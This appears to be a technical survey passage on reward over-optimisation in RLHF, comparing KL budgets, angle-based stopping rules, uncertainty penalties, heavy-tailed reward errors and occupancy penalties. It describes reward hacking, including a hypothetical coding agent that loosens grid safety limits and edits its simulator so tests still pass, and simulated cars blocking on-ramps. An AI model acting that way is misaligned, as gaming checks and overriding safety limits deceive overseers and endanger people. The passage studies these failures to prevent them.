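*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions, using 75 candidate actions, four temperatures and 60 test cases. When the error was in the dynamics, moderate temperatures gave better results than always choosing the top-scoring action. No single temperature was best on both of the paper's measures for every type of error.

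## Can the right budget be predicted from the quality of the proxy?

HedgeTune finds a good setting by comparing proxy scores with true ones. A developer without true scores may still know something about the proxy's quality, such as how many comparisons it was trained on. Aouad and colleagues ask how the KL budget $K$ should grow with that number.

### A budget that grows with the log of the data

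Their mathematical model has a large pool of possible responses. Each response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Any given response suits a prompt with probability $p$. The training data are $M$ comparisons, each showing which of two responses has the higher true reward. Whoever chooses the pairs does not know the rewards or the prompts to come. The base policy ignores rewards, so it averages $\mu$. If another policy uses the comparisons and stays within $K$ nats of the base policy on average, then

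$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, is the usual ceiling for Gaussian scores. The second comes from counting responses: $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of these suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so picking one gains nothing on average. The policy therefore cannot beat someone who knows the exact rewards of all the compared responses and picks the best suitable one.

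Let $Z$ be that best reward minus $\mu$, or zero if no suitable response is above average. For any $t > 0$, $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ over the suitable compared responses, where $R$ is a response's reward. Each term averages $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\ln(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

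The second inequality follows because the log of an average is never below the average of the logs. Minimising its right-hand side over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$.

To show that a policy can come close to the bound, Aouad and colleagues take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair once, which takes at most $M$ comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The base policy picks uniformly at random from the ranked responses that suit the prompt, while the new policy draws about $e^K$ of them at random and keeps the best. Its KL divergence from the base policy is at most $K$, and for large $K$ its gain is close to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Only about $p\sqrt{2M}$ ranked responses suit the prompt, so raising the budget above $\ln(p\sqrt{2M})$ brings no further gain.

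With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, the upper bound stops rising at 13.3 nats and the construction stops at 6.7 nats. These budgets correspond to best-of-$n$ with about 1.6 million and roughly 2,000 samples, respectively. The result therefore gives a growth rate for the budget but not an exact limit.

| Comparisons $M$ | Upper bound stops rising, $p = 1$ | Construction stops rising, $p = 1$ | Upper bound stops rising, $p = 0.01$ |
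|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 nats | 3.5 nats | 2.6 nats |
| 4,800 | 9.2 nats | 4.6 nats | 4.6 nats |
| 38,400 | 11.2 nats | 5.6 nats | 6.6 nats |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 6.7 nats | 8.7 nats |

The gap arises because the upper bound treats the rewards of up to 600,000 responses as known, while the construction ranks only 774. The best of 774 normal draws is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, below the upper bound of 5.2. A knockout tournament could find the best of 300,001 responses with the same number of comparisons, but it falls outside the model because each round's pairs depend on earlier results.

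Both limits grow with the logarithm of $M$, so adding data raises the budget slowly. Ten times as many comparisons raise the upper limit by 2.3 nats and the construction's limit by half that. Doubling the budget requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. If $K = \ln(pM)$ and $p = 1$, 1,000 comparisons support 6.9 nats, and 13.8 nats takes a million. That doubling increases the gain by only about 40%, because the gain grows with the square root of $K$.

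The same upper bound holds if the comparisons are noisy. In that case, Aouad and colleagues' construction ranks responses by the share of comparisons each one wins. The guaranteed gain has the same form but a smaller constant, which depends on how large the noise is relative to $\sigma$.

They conclude that $K$ should grow like $\log(pM)$, because a budget that grows more slowly wastes possible improvement and one that grows faster risks over-optimisation. The model doesn't support the second reason. The proxy in the proof is the average true reward given the data, so any policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected true reward. Optimising this proxy too hard brings no further gain, but it never lowers the expected true reward. True reward can fall only if the proxy has worse errors, which the model does not describe.

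### What the experiments measured

Aouad and colleagues then tested the growth rate on language models. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to compare pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts that users had sent to chatbots on a public comparison site. Each prompt had 600 responses, split into 300 pairs. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts. They then ran best-of-$n$ with each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold score across the values of $n$ they tried.

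For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores across ten data sizes, compared with 80% for a curve in $\sqrt M$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$. Across all three proxy sizes, the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation with noiseless labels, both for best-of-$n$ and for exponential tilting. When simulated noise changed a third of the labels, it accounted for 95% to 96% of the variation for the two smaller proxies.

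The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ without the square root explained 99.0% of the variation, and it fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ on noisy labels. The two curves are hard to tell apart in this range, where $\ln M$ only goes from 6.4 to 12.6. The square root fitted better for the larger proxies, and significantly better when the labels were noiseless.

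A developer choosing a budget also wants to know where the gold score peaks. Aouad and colleagues plot gold score against $n$ for four data sizes, but they fit only the height of the peak. They don't report the best $n$ at each data size or test whether its KL divergence grows with $\log M$. Their largest $n$ corresponds to a KL divergence of 8 nats, so the experiment could not have found a peak near 13.3 nats.

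The match between theory and experiment is also looser than the fits suggest. Each response appeared in only one training pair, so the data show only whether it won that one comparison. In the mathematical model, this limits the gain to 0.56 standard deviations, however many pairs there are. Almost none of the test responses appeared in the training data, so the mathematical model, taken literally, would allow almost no gain on them. The actual gains came from a network that generalises from one text to another, and the mathematical model represents this generalisation only loosely, through $p$.

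Gold scores were not normally distributed either, and had a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts the researchers examined. In their tilting experiments, they reweighted stored responses and did not train a policy. They list policy training as further work, along with more general reward distributions, adaptive choice of comparisons and human preferences.

A developer could still use the growth rate to adjust a budget that already works. If 5 nats was a good budget for a proxy trained on 10,000 comparisons, the two limits suggest raising it to between 6.2 and 7.3 nats for a proxy trained on 100,000, as long as $p$ stays the same. But the developer would need true scores to find the first budget.

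### A stopping point from an angle

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping point from the angle between the proxy and the true reward. They work with finite Markov decision processes, as Kosoy did, and describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The policy's average reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the matching reward.

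Each policy can be represented as a point in a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never randomise. A reward function is a direction through the solid. If the angle $\theta$ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is below 90°, moving straight along the proxy's direction raises both rewards. Eventually the path hits a face and has to turn along it. Each later turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, and at some point following it may start to lower the true reward.

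Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the path and the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction could be up to $\theta$ from the proxy's, on the side opposite the path, so the true reward might fall once $\alpha + \theta$ exceeds 90°, that is, when $\cos\alpha < \sin\theta$. A developer can calculate $\cos\alpha$ from the proxy alone, by dividing the current gain in proxy reward per unit of distance by the gain per unit on the first stretch, before the path hits a face. The rule is to stop just before this ratio falls below $\sin\theta$. At $\theta = 30°$, optimisation stops when the rate of gain has halved.

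We can apply the rule to the four-action example, which has only one state, so a policy's frequencies are just its action probabilities. If the policy starts with equal probabilities, and D scores 10 but is really worth 2 while the other scores are right, the angle is 78° and $\sin\theta$ is 0.98.

| Point on the path | A | B | C | D | Rate of proxy gain on the way there | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
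|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | – | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| A reaches zero | 0% | 8% | 17% | 75% | 1.00 | 8.17 | 2.17 |
| B reaches zero | 0% | 0% | 11% | 89% | 0.87 | 9.22 | 2.11 |
| Only D left | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.70 | 10.00 | 2.00 |

The rule stops when A reaches zero, because the next rate, 0.87, is below 0.98. True reward also peaks there. If D's score had been right, stopping there would have given 8.17 instead of 10. A developer who believed the angle was at most 30° would never have stopped, since none of the rates is below 0.5.

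Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the rate of proxy gain never rises along the path, the rule picks the point with the best worst-case true reward, given that the angle is at most $\theta$. They also give an objective that penalises movement at right angles to the proxy, for finding the policy with the best worst-case true reward anywhere in the solid. If $\theta$ is larger than the real angle, optimisation stops too soon, but true reward still doesn't fall. If $\theta$ is too small, the policy can do as badly as one trained with no limit.

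Tests of the stopping rule used small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated processes. Each run blended a random true reward with another random reward to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. As optimisation increased, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Given the correct angle between the proxy and the true reward, the stopping rule prevented all of these falls.

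On average, however, the early-stopping rule lost about 10% of the true reward in the random processes, 20% in the trees and 44% in grids with a cliff to avoid. Every type of environment had at least one case where it lost practically everything. Stopping early could not help in the four-fifths of cases where the true reward never fell. In the rest, a straight-line fit suggests that the rule broke even only when full optimisation would have lowered the true reward by about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies. The fit is loose, with an $R^2$ of 0.23.

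Most of the objections in the comments on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers' blog post about the paper, concern the angle $\theta$. John Wentworth argued that Goodhart's law "is about generalization, not approximation". He pointed out that maximising a proxy does little harm if it is close to the true reward everywhere. Problems arise when the proxy stops making sense under new behaviour, as when a bounty on dead snakes led people to farm snakes. One of the researchers replied that the angle gives every state and action equal weight, so two rewards can look alike under ordinary behaviour and still have a large angle between them. That answers the objection mathematically, but it also means a developer can't estimate $\theta$ by checking ordinary behaviour.

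Another commenter expected the rule to stop too early to be useful. An agent learning to play Mario by moving right would at first become more likely to fall into a pit, so its early progress would be consistent with a reward for falling into pits. Someone replied that a bound on the angle can exclude rewards this perverse. Large angles are a more general worry, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. At $\theta = 80°$, optimisation has to stop once the rate of gain drops by 1.5%.

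Applying the rule to a language model would be harder still, because every partial text is a separate state and nobody could list how often the model reaches each one. Karwowski and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the true reward at the stopping point, then continuing with a better proxy and a smaller angle.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

A third approach adjusts the proxy's scores so that hard optimisation does less damage. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score for an answer with a probability distribution, which could come from several reward models that score the same answer. They imagine an opponent who can shift this distribution towards lower rewards but has to pay $\beta$ for each nat of divergence. The worst the opponent can do is

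$$\tilde r = -\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

which equals $m - s^2/(2\beta)$ if the distribution is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The system then optimises $\tilde r$ with the same KL coefficient $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore means harder optimisation and also a larger deduction for uncertainty.

In the four-action example, suppose that only D's score of 10 is uncertain. The table gives the probability of D under the best policy.

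| $\beta$ | No uncertainty | $s = 1$ | $s = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| 2 | 37% | 34% | 16% |
| 1 | 97% | 95% | 25% |
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 0.1% |

With $s = 3$, the system first moves towards D as $\beta$ falls and then abandons it, because at $\beta = 0.5$ D's adjusted score is only 1. With $s = 1$, the deduction gives almost no protection. If D's true value is far below 10 but the reward models mostly agree on its score, the deduction will be too small to matter.

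Hahami and colleagues show that three common ways of combining reward models are special cases of the formula. A very large $\beta$ gives the average score, a $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest, and normally distributed scores give the average minus a multiple of the variance. Using this last version as an approximation can give too low a result when the scores are split. Suppose eight reward models score an answer at 1 and two score it at −1. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exact formula gives −0.84, but the normal approximation gives about −3, far below the lowest score. They still recommend the approximation for small groups of reward models, because the exact formula is sensitive to outliers. With five models, though, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 70%.

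The formula needs no separate setting for the weight on the variance because Hahami and colleagues set the opponent's penalty coefficient equal to the KL coefficient, $\beta$. They say they do this for simplicity, and the two could differ. The direction of the adjustment is also a choice, since they show that a Bayesian calculation without an opponent adds $s^2/(2\beta)$ instead of subtracting it. Their paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test the formula on real reward models, and a developer still has to choose $\beta$.

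Yu and colleagues give some evidence on how much the measure of uncertainty matters. Their caution method predicts the reward model's internal features, while an older technique they tested predicts the outputs of a random network. On GSM8K with 512 samples, their method reached 81.0% accuracy and the older technique reached at most 74.9%. They also prove that, in a simplified linear setting, caution beats best-of-$n$ by an amount that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log n}$. The proof needs strong assumptions about the networks and the rewards.

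### Estimating the missing quantity

Each rule replaces the unknown threshold with another quantity that a developer has to know or assume. For Aouad and colleagues it is $p$, since the developer already knows $M$. For Karwowski and colleagues it is the angle, and for the uncertainty rules it is the likely size of the error on each answer. The bound for best-of-$n$ in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* has the same structure. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is smallest at

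$$n = \left(\frac{2C}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/3},$$

where $C$ is again the coverage and $\varepsilon$ the proxy's root-mean-square error. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt M$, as statistical errors often do, the best $n$ grows like $M^{1/3}$ and its KL divergence like a third of $\log M$. This agrees with the logarithmic growth that Aouad and colleagues derive, although it starts from different assumptions.

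These two budgets depend logarithmically on $p$ and $\varepsilon$, so they are fairly tolerant of errors in either. A tenfold error in $p$ shifts the upper limit by about 2.3 nats, and a tenfold error in $\varepsilon$ shifts the best budget by about 1.5 nats. In best-of-$n$ terms, however, those shifts change the sample count by factors of about 10 and 4.6, respectively.

The larger danger is that the estimate misses the errors altogether. Suppose the proxy overrates one answer in 10,000 by a full point and scores the rest correctly, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. With $C = 16$, the best $n$ is again about 220. A developer who checks 1,000 of the base policy's answers against true scores has a 90% chance of finding no errors. The developer would then estimate $\varepsilon$ as zero, and the formula would set no limit on $n$.

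## Why is there no general threshold for too much optimisation?

For a given proxy, base policy and method, true reward can fall beyond some setting, and experiments with gold models have located many such settings. Developers can sometimes estimate one if they have extra information, such as true scores for a sample of outputs or the size of the proxy's error. This does not imply that some number of nats, or some value of $q$ or $n$, is too much optimisation for every system.

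In the four-action example, the best KL budget depends on D's true reward, so no single threshold works even when the base policy, proxy scores and method stay the same. If D's true reward is 10, the average true reward keeps rising up to the maximum divergence of 4.61 nats. If D's true reward is −100, the best budget is zero, and a budget of just 0.05 nats ($\beta = 5$) lowers the average true reward from 0.67 to about −3.3.

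If $v$ is the true reward and $r$ the proxy reward, differentiating the tilted policy's average gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[v]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(v, r).$$

True reward therefore rises with optimisation as long as the two rewards are positively correlated among the current policy's outputs, which at the start are the base policy's outputs. In the example, some tilting helps if D's true value is above about −5.5, but if the value is −5, the tilt at $\beta = 5$ does harm. The correlation can change sign at any divergence, and nobody can calculate it without true rewards.

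A proxy this bad is arguably unrealistic. A single threshold might still work for reasonable proxies and careful base policies, if cases that look reasonable behave similarly enough.

### Rare disasters need little divergence

Suppose the base policy causes a disaster with probability $d$ and a new policy causes it with probability $\alpha$. The KL divergence is smallest if the new policy changes nothing else, apart from scaling down the other probabilities to make room:

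$$K = \alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{d} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-d}.$$

When $d$ is one in a million and $\alpha$ is one in 100, the first term is 0.092 and the second is −0.010, so a divergence of 0.08 nats is enough to raise the risk ten-thousandfold. A quantiliser with the same divergence has $q = 0.92$. Because it caps every likelihood ratio at $1/q$, it can raise the risk by only about 9%.

| Disaster under base policy | Disaster under new policy | Smallest KL (nats) | Highest risk from a quantiliser at that KL |
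|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 | 1.09 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 2.9 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 48% | 6.0 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1% | 0.22 | 1.25 in a trillion |

The third row uses the lower of the two KL targets that Ziegler and colleagues set for story continuations. The last row shows that a much safer base policy hardly helps, because making the disaster a million times rarer under that policy adds only 0.14 nats to the divergence needed to raise its probability to 1%.

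These figures show what a budget permits, but a policy may not use it that way. When ordinary actions all have about the same proxy score, tilting makes a disaster ten thousand times as likely only if the disaster scores $9.2\beta$ higher. A disaster with an average score stays about as rare as before. The risk therefore depends on how far the proxy can overrate an output, which the KL budget does not measure.

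### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. Its results depend on whether the tail is heavy, meaning that the probability of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. The paper proves that if proxy scores have a heavy tail under the base policy, then for any average proxy score, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however small, some policy reaches that score within that limit.

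The proof constructs such a policy. Write $\bar F(t)$ for the base probability of a score above $t$. Raise this probability to $c/t$ and scale everything else down. The outputs above the threshold score more than $t$ each, so they add at least about $c$ to the average. The divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises, while the gain stays at $c$ or more. The table shows this for $\bar F(t) = 1/t^3$ and $c = 10$. The gain is 15 because scores above $t$ average $1.5t$.

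| Threshold $t$ | Base probability of a higher score | New probability | KL (nats) | Gain in average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 15 |

If the tail were exponential, with $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$, the same construction would need close to 10 nats however high the threshold.

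The true reward hardly changes if its tail is light. With normally distributed true rewards, a policy at 0.02 nats can be at most 0.2 standard deviations better than the base policy. Raising the KL coefficient $\beta$ doesn't solve the problem, because reward minus $\beta$ times KL has no maximum however large $\beta$ is. Kwa and colleagues call the outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", but their theorem shows only that optimisation can fail to increase the true reward. The outcome would be catastrophic only if the overrated outputs were also harmful.

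With light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward, they find instead that lowering $\beta$ raises average true reward without limit, provided true reward itself has no upper limit. If the tails are thinner than exponential, this happens because the weight $e^{(v+x)/\beta}$, where $v$ is true reward and $x$ is the error, splits into $e^{v/\beta}$ times $e^{x/\beta}$, so tilting acts on true reward as if there were no error. The same small $\beta$ could therefore be useless with one proxy and too high with another.

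Quantilisers have the same problem. Kwa and colleagues also analyse a system that accepts any output above a proxy threshold, which amounts to quantilising. If the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the accepted outputs become no better on average than the base policy's, because almost all very high scores come from huge errors on otherwise ordinary outputs.

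For example, suppose true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except that it overrates a random one in 1,000 outputs by 100 points. The top 1% of outputs by proxy score then have an average true reward 2.4 points above the overall average. If the proxy instead overrates one output in 100, the top 1% are all overrated outputs and are no better than average. The proxy is exact for at least 99% of outputs in both cases, but $q = 0.01$ is a good choice only in the first.

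Kwa and colleagues examined two real reward models to see which case applies to them. One was built on Pythia and has 1.4 billion parameters, and the other, Starling, has 7 billion. Each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2. The scores looked roughly normal for the Pythia model and for Starling on Llama 2's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because of an outlier.

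They also used an attack program to search for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama. Using it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This exploit requires far more divergence than the one-in-a-million disaster because it is one exact string of nonsense. The search does not measure flaws shared by many natural texts, which could be much more likely under the base policy.

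The tests are reassuring but limited. The researchers could not search all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. The assumption that errors are independent of quality probably fails in practice too, which the researchers offer as the likely reason why the gold-model experiments found over-optimisation although reward models look light-tailed. In one of their examples, the proxy makes normally distributed errors on answers of middling quality and scores all others correctly. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet raising the proxy threshold eventually selects only middling answers.

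Training may also fail to find the policies in the first theorem, which are only one family among many that score well. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow, which leaves room for real improvement. They are less hopeful about a fixed KL budget, or a controller that aims for one. To raise the proxy score further at the same divergence, a policy can make its exploits more extreme, but it then has to exploit less often or write worse answers. Once exploits supply most of the score, writing worse answers lowers it less than exploiting less often, so Kwa and colleagues expect true reward to end up near the base policy's.

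### Small changes in actions, large changes in outcomes

A KL limit on actions can also allow a large change in behaviour to build up over many actions. Suppose a controller chooses between a low and a normal dose 1,000 times. The base policy picks each dose half the time, and the new policy picks the low dose 60% of the time, a divergence of 0.02 nats per choice. The new policy gives at least 600 low doses in about half of its runs, while the base policy does so in about one run in seven billion. The divergence over all 1,000 choices is 20 nats, but a developer who looks only at the average per action sees 0.02.

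Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore limit the change in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, which they call its occupancy measure. (Kosoy's version of quantilisation also limits how often the agent visits each state.) Let $r$ now stand for the correlation between proxy and true reward over the base policy's states and actions, and let $\chi^2$ be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. With every gain in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

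$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the divergence rises to 4, the bound drops to −0.25. The formula suggests a penalty of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ (here 0.6) standard deviations of the proxy reward for each unit of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

This rule comes close to a general answer, but a developer has to know $r$. Suppose a proxy equals the true reward except in a one-in-a-million disaster, which has a true reward of −1,000. Ordinary rewards have a standard deviation of 1, so the disaster doubles the variance of the true reward and lowers $r$ from 1 to 0.71. A sample of 10,000 base actions has a 99% chance of containing no disasters, so the developer would probably estimate $r$ as 1 and apply no penalty. The bound also protects only against loss.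 Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but no policy makes the bound positive.

They compared the penalties in five environments. In a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars were meant to shorten commutes but were rewarded for average speed. Without a penalty, they blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely. In the other four, a policy set pandemic restrictions, gave insulin to simulated patients with diabetes, wrote answers scored by a reward model, or watered tomatoes in a grid where standing in a sprinkler made every plant look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better.

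| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |

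In the pandemic and glucose tasks, no coefficient on the action-level penalties clearly improved on the base policy. The glucose proxy rewarded spending less on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than usual stayed close to the base policy's actions, but patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in which states the policy visited achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward did (−43.4). Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, in general, almost no penalty based on action probabilities can guarantee a limit on the loss of true reward.

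The results favour the occupancy penalty, but choosing the best coefficient for each method required the true reward. The occupancy penalty is also harder to apply, because nobody can calculate occupancy divergence directly for a large system. The researchers instead trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' states and estimated the divergence from its output. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that answers once, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

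A KL penalty restrains a language model's plans only weakly, and it can be larger for a slightly odd style than for a complete change of plan. Suppose the base model would follow a certain plan in one response out of 1,000. A model that always follows that plan, but otherwise writes exactly as the base model would under it, diverges from the base model by 6.9 nats per response. A slightly odd style that adds 0.02 nats per token adds 10 nats over 500 tokens.

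### Base policies in unfamiliar situations

All of this assumes a good base policy, but the usual base policy for a language model only predicts what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that a policy can stay close to a prediction of trusted people without staying close to the people themselves. Suppose the people never take a certain action, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a probability of 0.1% because it can't rule the action out. The KL divergence of the people's behaviour from the imitator's can then be only 0.001 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes the action they never take.

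Their main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of the people's behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any explanation, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, then predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward. If the twin's program is $\Delta$ bits longer, its initial weight is $2^{-\Delta}$ times as large. The two fit the training data equally well, so training doesn't change this ratio. When the event happens, the imitator still gives the reward-seeking behaviour a weight of at least $2^{-\Delta}$, so an agent can adopt that behaviour with a divergence from the imitator of at most $\Delta$ bits.

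The extra length $\Delta$ covers a description of the event, a description of the reward, a number that depends on the history so far, and code to search for a good policy. If $\Delta$ were 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, it would be far above the budgets for single responses. But the theorem concerns an agent's whole lifetime, and a budget of 0.02 nats per token would add up to 693 nats after about 35,000 tokens.

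More training data barely helps, because the bound doesn't include the amount of data. Data matters only because more of it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. Aouad and colleagues let the budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, but in their model extra data improves only the knowledge of rewards, and they assume the base policy doesn't depend on rewards.

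The theorem shows that such a policy exists, not that training would find it. It is alarming only if near-maximal reward requires dangerous behaviour. Real networks also aren't ideal Bayesian predictors, so Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned an agent with a penalty for diverging from the language model Mixtral. They report that Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that the agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They don't recommend replacing KL with total variation distance, which is worse even with a perfect imitator. A total variation limit of 0.01 lets the agent take an action 1% of the time even if the base policy never takes it, whereas any finite KL budget would forbid this.

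In the LessWrong thread *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which shares the paper's title, a commenter suggested applying the penalty at several scales, so that a summary of the output would have to look normal as well as the individual tokens. The same commenter thought a penalty for departing from the people's real policy would do this automatically, but nobody can compute that penalty. Others argued about the drawbacks of imitation. One thought someone who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably extend normal behaviour to it as well. Another replied that rewards probably extend further than behaviour, since people can sensibly reward curing malaria even if they would not have taken the same steps themselves.

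### How much a designer would have to specify

The most pessimistic argument starts from the number of possible outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares a policy chosen without any information with an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy reward for outcomes. A robot with an untrained network falls over, but a superintelligent robot maximising a random reward function might rearrange the world. In a more practical example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

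They count performance below a threshold $V^\dagger$ as catastrophic, where $V^\dagger$ lies between the result of maximising an arbitrary reward and the result of acting without information. To stay above it, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

$$\frac{1}{p}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(V^\dagger\,\|\,\epsilon\big).$$

The second factor is the divergence between two coin flips with those chances of heads. The small number $\epsilon$ is the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has an average chance, across possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and $p$ is the highest of these averages. The $1/p$ appears because the designer doesn't know which safe outcomes will be achievable and has to provide for many of them.

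With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, the proxy needs about 4 million bits. The largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues has 300,000 comparisons, each of which supplies at most one bit. But 4 million bits is only half a megabyte, while Marklund and colleagues speak of millions or billions of terabytes because they assume that specifying one outcome might take terabytes. The divergence in the formula depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, ten bits are enough to pick out a safe one, however long its description.

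Their theorem also assumes that learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They extend it to groups of similar outcomes with the same reward, and argue that $1/p$ stays large if the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all unachievable. The argument depends heavily on that assumption. If each outcome in a group of 10 million had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, at least one would almost certainly be achievable, and $1/p$ would fall from a million to about 1. The real situation is presumably somewhere between these two cases, and the theorem doesn't determine where.

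In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove that some optimisation is better than none, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits of information the designer can supply, there is a proxy and a positive level of optimisation pressure, limited by a KL penalty, at which the agent does better than it would without any. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem proves that a good setting exists but gives no formula for it.

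### Bounds, caps, pessimism and experience

Bounding the proxy reward removes the heavy tail. If scores span a range $R$, exact tilting can make an output at most $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as before. With scores between 0 and 1, this factor is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, 148 at $\beta = 0.2$ and 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. The protection is weaker if the developer fixes a KL budget instead of $\beta$. Suppose all ordinary actions score 0 and a one-in-a-million disaster scores 1. Tilting with a budget of 0.08 nats then gives $\beta = 0.11$ and a 1% chance of disaster.

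Bounding rewards has other limits. Kwa and colleagues point out that clipped rewards would give a stock-trading agent no incentive to limit the size of a huge loss. Cohen and colleagues already assume utilities between 0 and 1, and Marklund and colleagues assume true rewards between −1 and 1, so their arguments don't rely on unbounded rewards.

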